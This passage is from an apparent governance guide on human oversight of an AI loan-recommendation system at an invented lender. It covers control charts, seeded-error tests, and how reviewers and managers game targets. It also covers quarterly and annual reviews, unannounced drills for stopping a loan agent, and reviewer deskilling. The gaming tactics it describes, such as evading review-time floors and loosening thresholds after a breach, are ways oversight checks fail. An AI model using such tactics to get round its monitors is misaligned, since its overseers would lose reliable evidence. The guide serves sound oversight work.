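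A control chart helps separate real changes from chance in indicators that the lender calculates every week. Walter Shewhart devised the method in the 1920s for manufacturing at the Bell telephone companies. The chart has a centre line at the baseline average and limits three standard deviations above and below it. A point outside the limits needs an explanation.

With 833 recommendations a week and a 4% override rate, the lender expects about 33 overrides a week, with a standard deviation of 5.7. Any count from 17 to 50 is within the limits. A slow decline can stay within them for months, so users of control charts also look for runs of results on the same side of the centre line, which here is about 33. Suppose reviewers make 28, 30, 27, 31, 29, 26, 30 and 28 overrides in eight successive weeks. Each count is within the limits, but all eight are below the centre line, and eight in a row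 would fall on the same side by chance less than 1% of the time. The average override rate has fallen to about 3.4%, just below the bottom of the lender's range.

A programme plots many points, so it needs limits as wide as three standard deviations to keep false alarms rare. If the lender charted all eight indicators it chose for loan review, it would plot 47 points a quarter. Limits at two standard deviations would produce about two false alarms every quarter, and limits at three about one every two years. Results often vary more from week to week than the formula assumes, for example because holidays bring in different applicants. If the baseline shows this extra variation, the lender should widen the limits to match.

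Control limits show whether performance has changed, not whether it is acceptable. Team B could catch 10% of errors every quarter and stay inside limits based on its own record, so the lender bases its red and amber thresholds on the harm it will tolerate. It should also keep the baseline fixed until it deliberately changes the AI or the review process. If it recalculated the centre line every quarter, a gradual decline in performance would lower the limits too.

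Pooling results from several quarters helps detect moderate declines, which a single quarter's test often misses. A team that has slipped from 70% to 60% has only a 43% chance of a red result in any one quarter. Over four quarters the lender has 160 tests and can set a pooled threshold of 65%. A team at 60% will fall below that threshold about 89% of the time, and a team at 70% about 7% of the time. The lender therefore catches about twice as many moderate declines at almost the same false-alarm rate.

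Pooling quarters can delay the detection of a sudden drop. Three quarters with 28 catches out of 40, followed by one with 20, add up to 104 out of 160, or exactly 65%. The pooled figure would raise no alarm even though the catch rate fell to 50% in the latest quarter. The lender therefore uses both tests, the quarterly one to detect sudden drops and the pooled one to detect gradual decline.

### Agreeing the response in advance

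Kornutick recommends colour-coded indicators that prompt the governance team to "investigate or intervene". The lender has to decide in advance which of the two is required, because people will usually choose to investigate in a busy week.

| Trigger | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly coverage below 98.5% | Head of review team | Brings in standby reviewers or holds back new recommendations by the next working day |
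| Override rate outside 3.5–6% | Quality team | Re-reads 100 overrides if the rate is high, or 100 accepted low-confidence cases if it is low, within two weeks |
| Seeded-error catch rate below 70% | Head of review team | Goes through the missed cases with reviewers within two weeks |
| Seeded-error catch rate below 60% | Head of review team | Has a second person review every low-confidence recommendation from the next working day |
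| Marked change in escalations | Head of review team | Asks reviewers why, and checks how the escalated cases ended |

When the catch rate is red, the quality team also places another 40 seeded errors over the next four weeks. A team that catches 70% of errors would fail both tests by chance about 0.4% of the time, and a team that catches 50% would fail both about 75% of the time. After a second failure, the chief risk officer suspends AI recommendations for the types of loan where reviewers missed most errors. The second reviews start before the repeat test is finished because they are easy to undo, and another month of missed errors would not be.

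Someone must check that each response is possible. The AI makes 1,600 low-confidence recommendations a quarter, or about 27 a day, and giving them second reviews would take about 290 minutes a day. The ten reviewers have about 170 minutes a day to spare, so the plan would fail on its first day unless the lender had already arranged for an eleventh reviewer.

The quality team should report red results to the chief risk officer as well as to the head of the review team, who may be reluctant to pass on bad news. Only the chief risk officer should be able to waive an action, in writing and with a reason, and the quarterly review should cover every waiver.

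### How people game targets

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that statistical relationships tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. Goodhart's law is now usually taken to mean that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. People change their behaviour to improve the number, and the number stops indicating what it used to.

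A minimum override rate, for example, can make decisions worse while making a team look more active in the report. Suppose the lender requires Team A to make 500 overrides a quarter instead of 400, and the reviewers, having found no more errors, choose the extra 100 cases at random. Of the 9,600 recommendations they had accepted, 150 were wrong, so the extra overrides will correct one or two errors and reverse about 98 good decisions.

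Minimum review times have a similar weakness. If the software won't accept a decision for 11 minutes, a reviewer can read for four and leave the file open for another seven. The recorded time will meet the minimum, and the lender will lose its best evidence of skimming. The lender's floor for review times can still prompt useful questions, as long as managers don't reward reviewers for exceeding it.

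Speed targets damage oversight most directly because reviewers can meet them only by reviewing less carefully. A target of 30 cases a day would give each of the lender's reviewers less than seven minutes per case for a review that takes 11. A KPMG partner in India warns in Business Today that when a team used to 50 decisions a day faces 500, review can turn into approval without anyone deciding that it should.

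### Robodebt and the pressure for volume

Robodebt, the Australian scheme for reclaiming welfare payments, shows how volume targets can affect a whole organisation. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, traced the scheme from a pilot in April 2015 to November 2019, when the government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income.

Averaging meant spreading a person's yearly income evenly over the fortnights in which they were supposed to have worked. Suppose a woman earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, when she correctly claimed benefits. Averaging her income over the full year would make it appear that she earned $1,000 every fortnight, even when she had no income, and therefore owed money back.

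Compliance officers used to examine the file, speak to the recipient and ask employers for information. The new scheme aimed to remove most of that human work, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, passages from the commission's report compiled by the campaign group Self Employed Australia. If recipients didn't provide details explaining a discrepancy, the system applied averaging. A whistleblower alleged in 2017 that staff were not allowed to check the results against evidence people had already provided.

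The department had been warned by an internal analysis in 2014, in which just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the manually calculated amount, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). The pilot suggested that about 60% of the planned interventions would produce debts that were probably inaccurate. But the commission found, in a passage that Self Employed Australia reproduces, that decision-makers measured success by the number of reviews completed and the money saved. In 2016 senior managers applied intense pressure and reported unprecedented numbers of reviews to the minister, without mentioning staff concerns or system problems.

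The pressure also reached individual staff. A former compliance officer told the inquiry that managers ranked colleagues on a spreadsheet by calls made and debts raised. The targets also made problems harder to fix. The New Daily (2022) reports testimony from Karen Harfield, a general manager in the department, that senior staff resisted an overhaul because budget targets required more interventions.

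The government eventually repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling $1.751 billion. Volume targets were only part of the cause, because averaging as the scheme used it was unlawful however fast staff worked. But the targets help to explain why so many warnings had so little effect, since a slower and more accurate process would have looked like failure on the measures managers were watching.

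### Remedies and their limits

The usual remedy for gaming is to pair each target with a measure that gets worse when people game it. The lender can report the number of cases reviewed alongside the seeded-error catch rate, and the override rate alongside the share of overrides that prove right. The 100 token overrides would lower that share from 87.5% to about 70%, below the 79% that the lender's targets imply.

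Pairing doesn't help if nobody has to act on the second measure. Robodebt's managers had a count of reviews and, from 2014, evidence about the reviews' accuracy, but they focused on the count. If the department had agreed beforehand to halt the scheme when more than, say, 5% of debts differed from a manual calculation, the pilot could not have gone ahead unless somebody openly broke the rule. Such a rule might still have failed in a department under that much pressure, so it helps if people outside the management chain also see the figures. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended better ways for frontline staff to give feedback, and asked the government to consider a body with the power to audit automated decisions.

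Unannounced tests are harder to game because reviewers don't know which cases are tests. Reviewers can still learn to recognise them, particularly if the quality team places them all in the last week of the quarter. Managers can also game the tests by asking the quality team to plant errors that are easier to spot, or by warning reviewers when tests are due. The quality team should therefore choose the errors and their timing without consulting anyone who is judged on the results.

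Keeping test scores out of individual pay removes much of the motive to cheat. Individual scores are also too unreliable to base pay on, as the airport data showed. Each of the lender's reviewers now gets only four seeded errors a quarter. If all ten reviewers have a true catch rate of 70%, two or three will catch all four errors and three or four will catch two or fewer, so a bonus based on these scores would depend largely on chance. The KPMG partner similarly advises organisations to use data on interventions and consistency "developmentally rather than punitively".

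Even with this remedy, reviewers may still believe that a low score will keep them from being promoted, and a manager whose own bonus depends on the team's result will press reviewers to score well. The lender should therefore also leave test scores out of the bonus of whoever heads the review team. It must still be able to deal with a reviewer who persistently approves files without reading them. Four tests a quarter are too few to show that someone is doing this, but a supervisor can sit with the reviewer, go through a day's files and see what the reviewer reads.

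## The quarterly review

A threshold tells a named person what to do when one indicator goes wrong. It can't settle what several indicators mean together, or whether the lender should hire more staff, slow down or stop. The lender decides these things at a quarterly review. (Its figures are again invented.)

### What the meeting decides and who attends

For each AI system, the meeting decides whether the lender will keep using it as it is, change how people review it, restrict it or stop it. The lender's agenda has six items:

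1. Actions from the last meeting, and whether their owners finished them
2. Red and amber results since then, the responses to them, and any waivers
3. The indicators for each system, read together
4. Errors that reached customers, and what the lender has done for those customers
5. Changes expected next quarter, such as a new model version or more applications
6. Decisions, each with an owner and a date

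The chief risk officer chairs the meeting because her pay doesn't depend on the number of loans. The other indicator owners attend, along with the quality team, the manager who handles appeals, a developer and one reviewer chosen by colleagues. The reviewer can report problems that managers may not know about, such as a new screen that hides the payslips.

US bank supervisors use the term "effective challenge" for criticism by people with enough expertise, independence and standing to change something. The lender's quality team has the expertise and independence, but it has the standing only if the chair acts on its findings.

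The chief risk officer or a named deputy can suspend the AI at any time, without calling a meeting. The head of the review team can hold back new recommendations. The head of lending operations may object, but only the chief risk officer can lift the suspension, and she needs new test results to do so. Restarting should be harder than stopping, because a needless pause delays some loans, while a premature restart can harm the applicants whom review is meant to protect.

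### What cannot wait for the meeting

Some events need action within a day or so:

- A red result on any threshold
- A grave error that has reached a customer, or several similar errors that suggest a common cause
- A broken data feed, or overrides that never reached the payment system
- More cases than reviewers can check carefully
- A new version of the model, which needs fresh tests

The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises UK banks, takes a similar line on models in general. In its *Model risk management principles for banks*, it asks firms to tell model owners, users, validators and senior managers promptly when a model breaches its limits. Firms should also consider restricting a model when tests show that a significant breach has happened or is likely. The lender can therefore consider a restriction before a breach happens, because it can see from a forecast of applications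 that its reviewers will run out of time.

### Whether any rule requires a quarterly meeting

Reviewing every quarter is usually a management practice that follows the calendar for financial results. It suits the lender because its quality team spreads 40 seeded errors over a quarter. Articles 14 and 26 of the EU's AI Act don't require quarterly reviews, and neither does the current guidance on models and AI from the main bank supervisors in the UK and the United States.

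The UK principles call for "regular reports" to the board but don't specify how often. The Prudential Regulation Authority (2023) does expect firms to assess themselves against the principles at least once a year and share the findings with their boards. The principles have been in effect since 17 May 2024. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Appendices to LIAF01/26* (2026) changed one paragraph, about firms newly allowed to use their own capital models, but did not change the text on board reports. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS6/23* (2023), the principles apply only to firms with permission to calculate their capital requirements with internal models. Many lenders don't have this permission but can still use the principles as a template.

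In April, the US Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced its 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, so a policy that still cites SR 11-7 needs updating. The new guidance allows the frequency of monitoring reports to vary by model and sets no schedule for reports to the board. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, is not enforceable, and excludes generative and agentic AI. It could cover a conventional credit-scoring model but not the lender's agent. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), which announces the same guidance to national banks, adds that the agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI.

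The Monetary Authority of Singapore issued AI guidelines for all financial institutions on 7 October 2026. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* reports that boards and senior managers must regularly review AI policies and risks and set up internal reporting of incidents. Firms don't need a separate AI committee if their existing structures work, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, so a firm could hold its review within its existing risk committee. The oversight requirements take effect on 7 October 2027 and the controls on AI systems themselves a year later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*.

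An organisation's policy, licence or customer contracts may still require quarterly reports, so the compliance team should check those too.

### One meeting at the example lender

At the start of October, the lender's developers released a new version of the model. In the same week, a price-comparison website began sending the lender extra applicants. The number of reviewers stayed at ten.

| Invented figures for the example lender | Last quarter | This quarter |
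|---|---|---|
| AI recommendations | 10,000 | 14,000 |
| Average review time | 12 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Override rate | 4.0% | 2.1% |
| Seeded errors caught | 28 of 40 (70%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| Appeals upheld | 30 of 300 (10%) | 65 of 420 (15.5%) |

(These figures assume that 10% of refused applicants appeal, twice the share in the earlier example.)

Coverage stayed above 99% because reviewers hurried. The catch rate is below the red threshold of 60%, and the override rate is below its range of 3.5% to 6%. The agreed responses have therefore begun by the time the group meets on 11 January. A second person is reviewing every low-confidence recommendation, and the quality team is repeating the seeded test and re-reading 100 low-confidence recommendations that reviewers accepted.

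The head of lending operations thinks the figures are mostly good news. He argues that a better model makes fewer mistakes, so reviewers have less to correct and can work faster. The head of the review team thinks her staff are rushing.

With 14,000 cases, ten reviewers have only 8.6 minutes for each. The average review time would have fallen however conscientious they were, so the fall alone doesn't establish that they were careless. But a careful review takes 11 minutes, so they don't have enough time to review every case carefully.

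An override rate of 2.1% fits both explanations. If reviewers still catch 70% of errors and wrongly override about 0.5% of correct recommendations, the AI's error rate has dropped from 5% to 2.3%. If the AI's error rate is still 5%, reviewers now catch only about 32% of its errors.

The seeded errors are better evidence because the quality team chose them, so their number and difficulty don't depend on how good the AI is. The team confirms that it used the same mix of errors in both quarters. (The annual review checks whether the tests themselves are sound.) Even so, the fall from 28 to 20 is only suggestive. If the true catch rate had not changed, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would arise by chance about 7% of the time (two-sided p = 0.07). Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives p = 0.11. A better AI might also have weakened review indirectly, by making errors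 rarer and so easier to miss.

The lender was still right to begin second reviews without waiting for stronger evidence, because a catch rate of 50% would be unacceptable even if it had been 50% all along.

The appeals are the most useful evidence for choosing between the explanations. The appeals figure rose from 10% to 15.5% (p ≈ 0.03), whereas a better AI with equally good review should have lowered it. The quality team works out how many upheld appeals each explanation would produce, assuming that the number is proportional to the number of wrong decisions. Last quarter, there were about 200 wrong decisions and 30 upheld appeals.

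| Explanation (invented figures) | AI error rate | Catch rate | Wrong decisions after review | Upheld appeals expected | Wrong cases expected in the 100 re-read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better AI, same review | 2.3% | 70% | 167 | 25 | 3 |
| Better AI, weaker review | 3.2% | 50% | 294 | 44 | 7 |
| Same AI, weaker review | 5% | 32% | 546 | 82 | 15 |

The lender upheld 65 appeals, which is between the figures in the last two rows and far above the figure in the first. The head of lending operations may be right that the model has improved, but that can't explain the number of upheld appeals unless review has also weakened.

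Two other explanations need ruling out. The appeal panel might have become more generous, but the appeals manager reports that its members and rules have not changed. The website might have sent applicants whose finances are harder to assess, which would have increased the AI's errors. But reviewers who were as good as before would then have overridden more recommendations, and the reviewers actually overrode fewer.

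### Choosing a response

The volume of recommendations is a problem whichever of the last two rows is closer to the truth. The board tolerates up to 150 missed errors a quarter. At an error rate of 3.2%, the AI makes about 445 errors in 14,000 recommendations, and reviewers would have to catch 66% of them to stay within that limit. At an error rate of 5%, it makes 700, and they would have to catch 79%, which is more than they managed even when they had enough time.

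The group compares four options.

| Option | What it requires | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| More reviewers | 13 reviewers for 14,000 cases | Hiring and training take three months |
| Lower volume | Turning off the comparison website, which returns volume to about 10,000 | Loses 4,000 applications a quarter |
| Second reviewer for grave cases | 44 minutes a day from a senior credit officer | Does nothing about other errors |
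| Suspension | Staff who can assess every application without the AI | The same overstretched reviewers would have to do it |

At the current volume, the team cannot sustain the second reviews that began in January. First reviews of 233 cases a day take about 2,570 minutes, and second reviews of the low-confidence cases take another 410. Even with the standby reviewer, the team has only 2,200 minutes a day. The lender had checked that second reviews were feasible, but it assumed 10,000 cases a quarter. At that volume, the first reviews, second reviews and test cases would barely fit, taking just under 2,190 minutes a day.

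So the group turns off the website first. It adds second reviews of loans secured on the applicant's home, where a wrong approval can do the most damage. About four of these loans a day don't currently get a second review because their confidence level is too high. The group also approves three new reviewers, because the lender eventually wants the extra business back.

It decides against immediate suspension because, in all three rows of the table, fewer wrong decisions remain after human review than the AI would make alone, and the repeat test will finish within three weeks. If the quality team had found several ruinous loans among the missed cases, the chief risk officer should have suspended home-secured lending that day.

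The group must also consider applicants whom the lender has already turned down or approved. Reviewers accepted roughly 2,100 low-confidence recommendations last quarter, and re-reading all of them would take nearly 400 hours. The group agrees to pay outside credit specialists to re-read them all if the sample of 100 contains six or more wrong decisions.

This is the record that the chief risk officer signs:

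| Entry | Record for AI loan recommendations, 11 January |
|---|---|
| Finding | Review has probably weakened. The AI may have improved as well. |
| Evidence | 20 of 40 seeded errors caught, 65 of 420 appeals upheld, 8.6 minutes for an 11-minute review |
| Decision 1 | Head of lending operations turns off the comparison website on 12 January. |
| Decision 2 | A senior credit officer reviews all other home-secured approvals from 12 January. |
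| Decision 3 | Head of review team hires three reviewers, trained by 12 April. |
| Decision 4 | Quality team reports on the 100 re-read cases by 18 January. Six or more wrong decisions start the full re-reading, refusals first. |
| Decision 5 | Head of review team starts reporting any week in which the workload ratio exceeds 100%, and holds back the excess. |
| Rejected option | Immediate suspension, because the repeat test is unfinished and no ruinous loan has come to light |
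| Disagreement | Head of lending operations believes that the new model explains most of the fall in overrides. |
| What would change the decision | A repeat catch rate below 60% leads to suspension for the loan types with most misses. The website returns only after a passed test and with 13 trained reviewers. |
| Next check | Chief risk officer, 1 February |

Decision 5 corrects an omission by the lender, which calculated the workload ratio every week but had never set a threshold for it. As a result, nobody had to respond when the ratio stayed near 128% for three months.

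Recording the disagreement takes one line and lets the next meeting see whose explanation the re-reading supported. The rejected option is also worth recording, because if a ruinous loan appears in February, the board will want to know what the group knew when it kept the system running.

### The one-page board report

The Prudential Regulation Authority wants reports to the board to describe how well controls work, the significant risks from individual models and from all models combined, significant changes in performance, and how far the firm complies with its own framework. The board may receive these reports through a committee, but the regulator still holds the board ultimately responsible and expects it to understand enough to challenge senior managers.

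A one-page report is enough if it starts with the worst results. The lender's report for the quarter first states that reviewers probably missed between 220 and 480 of the AI's errors, against a tolerance of 150. It then lists the actions under way, with owners and dates. The board must decide whether to accept a continued breach until the repeat test or suspend the system now. The rest of the page lists each grave error, then overdue actions and waivers. Systems with no red or amber results share one line.

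The page must not give a single average for all systems. The lender might, for example, also have people reviewing AI outputs in three other areas.

| Seeded errors caught, of 40 (invented figures) | Last quarter | This quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Loan recommendations | 28 | 20 |
| Fraud alerts | 31 | 34 |
| Credit-limit changes | 30 | 33 |
| Complaint sorting | 31 | 33 |
| All systems | 120 of 160 (75%) | 120 of 160 (75%) |

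A board that saw only the last line would conclude that nothing had changed and that the lender was comfortably above its 70% threshold. Weighting the average by volume could hide the loan team's result even more, because fraud software may produce a hundred alerts for every loan application. Small improvements in the other three teams don't help an applicant whom the loan team wrongly refused.

### Signs of an empty review

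Some organisations hold the meeting every quarter and change nothing, which is usually clear from the minutes. If indicators have moved sharply and the group has only "noted" them, without changing staffing, volume, software or rules, it is no longer using the meeting to make decisions. A quarter in which the indicators changed little may need no decisions, but the minutes should then explain why the group was satisfied.

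Another sign is that the same actions reappear from one set of minutes to the next with new due dates. IF4IT's *Enterprise AI Governance Best Practices*, a guide from an information-technology foundation, suggests counting open and overdue remediation actions, repeated control failures and policy exceptions. The number of open actions can mislead, since a group that finds more problems will also have more open actions. The age of the oldest open action is harder to excuse. If an action misses two deadlines, the lender sends it to the board, which can fund it or openly accept the risk.

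The most serious sign is a threshold loosened just after a breach. Suppose the head of lending operations had proposed in January to set the red threshold at 50%, arguing that the seeded errors were too hard. A score of 20 out of 40 is not below 50%, so the result would no longer have been red, and nobody would have had to act on it. Under the new threshold, a team that really catches half of all errors would get a red result in about 44% of quarters, compared with 87% under the old one.

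He might have been right about the test, and thresholds do sometimes need correcting. But the lender should first carry out the response the old threshold requires. The quality team can then examine how difficult the files were, and the board, which set the tolerance for harm, can decide whether to change the threshold from the following quarter. For a year afterwards, the report should show results against both the old and new thresholds.

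## The annual review and independent audit

At a quarterly meeting, managers take the design of the oversight programme as given and decide about staff, volume and software. Once a year they need to question the design itself. A single quarter has too few incidents and test results for that. The example lender holds its annual review in March, when it has the results of 160 seeded errors, a year of incidents and the first repayment records for last year's loans. (The lender's figures are again invented.)

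### Whether the assumed harms still hold

The lender chose its indicators after naming two harms, unaffordable loans and wrongful refusals. Each year the quality team reads the complaints, upheld appeals and defaults, and sorts each one under a listed harm or "other". If many fall under "other", the list is out of date. The team also compares the AI uses the board approved with those in the system's log. If branch staff have started using loan recommendations to set overdraft limits, nobody is reviewing those decisions. They will also be missing from the coverage figure, because nobody added them to the cases that require review.

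The lender may also have misjudged how bad a harm is. Suppose the board tolerated many wrongful refusals because it assumed that those applicants could borrow elsewhere on similar terms. The lender contacts 50 people whom it wrongly refused and learns that 20 took out much more expensive loans. The true share is probably between 28% and 54%, so the assumption was wrong even at the lower end. The board should tolerate fewer wrongful refusals, which means reviewers need a higher catch rate.

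Defaults take too long to appear to be useful in weekly checks, but they can show that the lender's standard for judging recommendations is faulty. By that standard, a recommendation is wrong if it conflicts with a careful reading of the file under the credit policy. If loans that senior credit officers considered sound default twice as often as expected, the policy needs correcting, and so do the test results that depend on it.

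The seeded errors need a similar check. Over the year, blind re-review found 74 wrong AI recommendations, and reviewers had corrected 46 of them (62%). They caught 104 of the 160 seeded errors (65%). The rates are close, so the seeded errors were probably about as hard to catch as the real ones.

### Back-testing the indicators

Back-testing means applying indicators to past data to see whether they would have given warning. The lender does it in five steps:

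1. List the year's incidents from complaints, appeals, re-review and IT records, so that the list doesn't depend on the indicators.
2. Record when each incident began, which may be long before anyone noticed it.
3. Give the year's charts to someone who doesn't know those dates, and ask where they would have acted.
4. Compare their marks, and the thresholds that the lender actually crossed, with the dates.
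5. Count the alarms that no incident followed.

The third step guards against hindsight, since a small dip looks like an obvious warning to anyone who knows what came next.

| Incident (invented) | How the lender found it | Earlier warning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| February: a data transfer undid 41 overrides | Weekly comparison of overrides with decisions sent | None. The monthly override test had passed. | Repeat the test after every software change |
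| May: a broken data feed distorted recommendations for three days | A developer noticed | None. Overrides rose to 47 that week, within the control limits. | Check the feed daily |
| August: two reviewers fell ill and the others hurried | Appeals in October | Workload ratio of 115%, but no threshold | Threshold of 100%, in force since January |
| September: the AI misread maternity pay | Blind re-review | None. No seeded error was of this kind. | Seed this error |
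| October to December: applications rose by 40% | Seeded errors and appeals | Workload ratio near 128% from the start, but no threshold | Threshold of 100%, in force since January |

The early-warning indicators missed three of the five incidents. The workload ratio warned of the other two, but nobody was required to act on the warning.

The lender introduced the new workload threshold in response to the last quarter, so the first three quarters are a fairer test of it. The ratio exceeded 100% in four scattered weeks out of 36. Customers won 90 appeals against decisions from those quarters. If workload made no difference, about ten of those decisions should have come from the four weeks, but 18 did, which would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. The threshold seems worth keeping.

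The lender should usually drop an indicator that raises many alarms if none is followed by an incident. An indicator that never raises an alarm is harder to judge, especially if it is meant to detect something rare and serious. The lender can test it with a drill that creates the condition it is meant to detect.

### Drills in stopping the system

A drill has to be unannounced. The EDPS describes how an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while the safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. She would probably have passed a braking test if Uber had warned her about it first.

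The lender's head of IT runs four drills a year on the agent that completes loan applications, at times that only she and the chief risk officer know:

1. She has a test copy of the agent start sending offers to people who have withdrawn their applications, and routes the alert to the reviewers' normal screens.
2. An observer records when the alert appears, when somebody recognises the problem, when somebody decides to stop the agent, and when it takes its last action.
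3. IT staff look for half-finished applications, queued messages and passwords that still work.
4. The team processes applications by hand for half a day.
5. The chief risk officer decides whether the conditions for restarting the agent are met.

In one drill, the alert appeared at 14:00 and a reviewer recognised the problem at 14:06. Only the chief risk officer or her deputy could suspend the agent, and the reviewer didn't reach either of them until 14:19. The agent stopped at 14:20, but 12 queued offers still went out over the next 11 minutes. At its normal pace, the agent would have taken about 89 actions in the first 20 minutes. Most of the delay came from the rule about who could press the stop button. The lender now lets any reviewer pause the agent for an hour, and is having IT change the button so that it also empties the queue.

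The pass rate alone is weak evidence that a procedure works, because one that fails half the time would still pass four drills in a row about 6% of the time. The annual review should focus on what slowed people down and whether the same delay recurred after the lender had supposedly fixed it.

### Whether reviewers can still do the task unaided

Reviewers who always see the AI's answer may get worse at reaching their own. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using AI to detect polyps in late 2021. They compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after.

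The outcome was the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer). It fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience doesn't explain the drop.

Other explanations are possible because the study was observational and compared different patients at different times. The centres also performed many more examinations in the second period, about 1,380 including those with AI, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. Nobody knew how many adenomas the patients really had. Three months is too short to show whether the effect lasts, or whether doctors had lost skill or were just less attentive when the AI was off. The study is a good reason to test for deskilling,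 but it doesn't establish how much to expect in other work.

The lender can run a better-controlled test because it can use files with known answers. It prepares two sets of 40 closed files without AI recommendations. Five reviewers take set A and five take set B. A year later they swap, so both years use the same files but no reviewer sees a file twice. The test takes each reviewer about a day.

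| Invented results | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions without AI | 380 of 400 (95%) | 360 of 400 (90%) |
| Expected wrong decisions if 10,000 cases had to be decided without AI | 500 | 1,000 |

A simple test gives p of about 0.01, although the true uncertainty is larger because several reviewers judge each file. The fall matters most if the lender has to suspend its AI. In the first year the reviewers could have replaced it without loss of accuracy, but replacing it now would double the number of wrong decisions.

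The lender can respond by regularly giving reviewers cases without a recommendation and repeating the test after six months. It should report new staff's results separately, because they may never have learned to assess an application alone. If so, they need initial training rather than practice.

### Ben Green's objection to oversight policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms in government. He argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect, such as recognising an algorithm's mistakes and correcting its biases. The policies then do harm by making flawed algorithms look safe enough to adopt. Agencies and vendors can point to the human overseer when they introduce a system, and blame that person when it fails.

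The EDPS similarly criticises treating oversight as a safety net for defective systems. Its example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which in some cases recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments. According to the EDPS, the system's providers relied on oncologists to catch the errors, but many oncologists lacked the time or understanding to challenge the system's recommendations.

Green wants institutions to take over much of the burden of oversight. Before adopting an algorithm for a decision, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. It would then have to let the public review and approve the justification.

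Green's view of human ability may be too bleak. Hotline workers in Allegheny County often resisted faulty risk scores, and the judge in Dane County did better than the risk assessment alone. These results weaken his generalisation but support his demand for evidence, because researchers had to measure the decisions to discover how well people did.

Johann Laux's *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023) starts from a similar worry about overseers but proposes keeping them, in institutions designed on the assumption that they will sometimes be incompetent or biased. As the EDPS summarises his proposal, organisations would justify each system in a detailed report, limit or rotate the terms of overseers and auditors, involve several people in decisions, and define each body's powers narrowly. They would also publish the results of empirical tests of their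 oversight, and people affected could go to court.

But institutions can fail in the same way as individual reviewers. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power over the grading algorithm. A public body that approves every justification it receives would give a flawed system even more legitimacy than a reviewer who approves every output would. Green's proposal also depends on democratic approval, which a private lender can't obtain. The lender's board can demand the same evidence, but it has a financial interest in the outcome.

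### Keeping, redesigning or replacing review

Green's argument suggests that the lender's board ask whether it would use this AI if nobody reviewed the recommendations. It would not, because the AI makes about 500 errors a quarter and the board tolerates 150. The lender therefore depends on review to keep errors within that limit, and needs good evidence that it works.

The lender decides separately for each kind of error, after checking that reviewers remove more errors than they add:

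- It keeps review as it is where reviewers catch enough errors in ordinary conditions.
- It redesigns review where they do well in good conditions but badly in ordinary ones. Reviewers had caught only 12 of 30 errors about seasonal income. In a trial with twelve months of earnings on the screen, they caught 24 of 30.
- It replaces review where they fail even in good conditions. With twice the usual time, reviewers spotted only three of 20 forged payslips. The lender decides to check payslips against employers' payroll records instead.

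The lender also needs to test a replacement. Until the payroll check has passed that test, the lender should keep the reviewers and restrict the loans most exposed to forgery.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for AI management systems, the policies and processes an organisation uses to manage its AI. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001* (2023) has the same text as the international edition. European standards bodies adopted the international standard without modification in March 2026, as EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026. Clause 9 contains the main requirements for checking whether the management system works.

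| Requirement | What the organisation must do | What the lender could show |
|---|---|---|
| Performance evaluation (9.1) | Decide what to measure, which methods will give valid results, when to measure and when to analyse the results; evaluate effectiveness; keep evidence | Indicator definitions, seeded-error results, back-test |
| Internal audit (9.2) | Check at planned intervals that the system meets the organisation's own rules and the standard, and that it works in practice; choose impartial auditors | An audit by staff outside lending and the quality team |
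| Management review (9.3) | Have top management consider past actions, changes, audit results and trends, and decide on improvements | Signed minutes of the annual review |

The standard requires these at "planned intervals", which need not be annual, though an organisation that wants to stay certified can normally expect an outside audit at least once a year. Other clauses support the review. Clause 7.2 requires organisations to evaluate whether steps such as training gave people the competence they needed, so a list of attendees is not enough. Clause 10.2 requires them to look for similar problems elsewhere after something goes wrong.

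Human oversight appears mainly in the guidance on implementing controls. The Bureau of Indian Standards text suggests having reviewers with authority to override the AI and says overseers should be trained in their duties, but it sets no target for the share of AI errors they should catch.

The standard defines effectiveness as the extent to which an organisation carries out its planned activities and achieves its planned results. A lender that planned only for a person to sign every case could meet that definition while its reviewers missed most errors. The standard does warn in a note that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect". An internal auditor should therefore first ask whether the planned results include catching errors, and only then whether the lender achieved them.

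### Why a signature is weak evidence

Financial auditors have long had to judge controls that consist of one person reviewing something. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US-listed companies, gave advice on such controls in *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013), after its inspectors found repeated weaknesses in audits. According to the alert, verifying that somebody signed off a review provides "little or no evidence by itself" that the control is effective. The PCAOB has since renumbered the standards cited in the alert, so auditors should look up the current versions, but the reasoning applies well to AI review.

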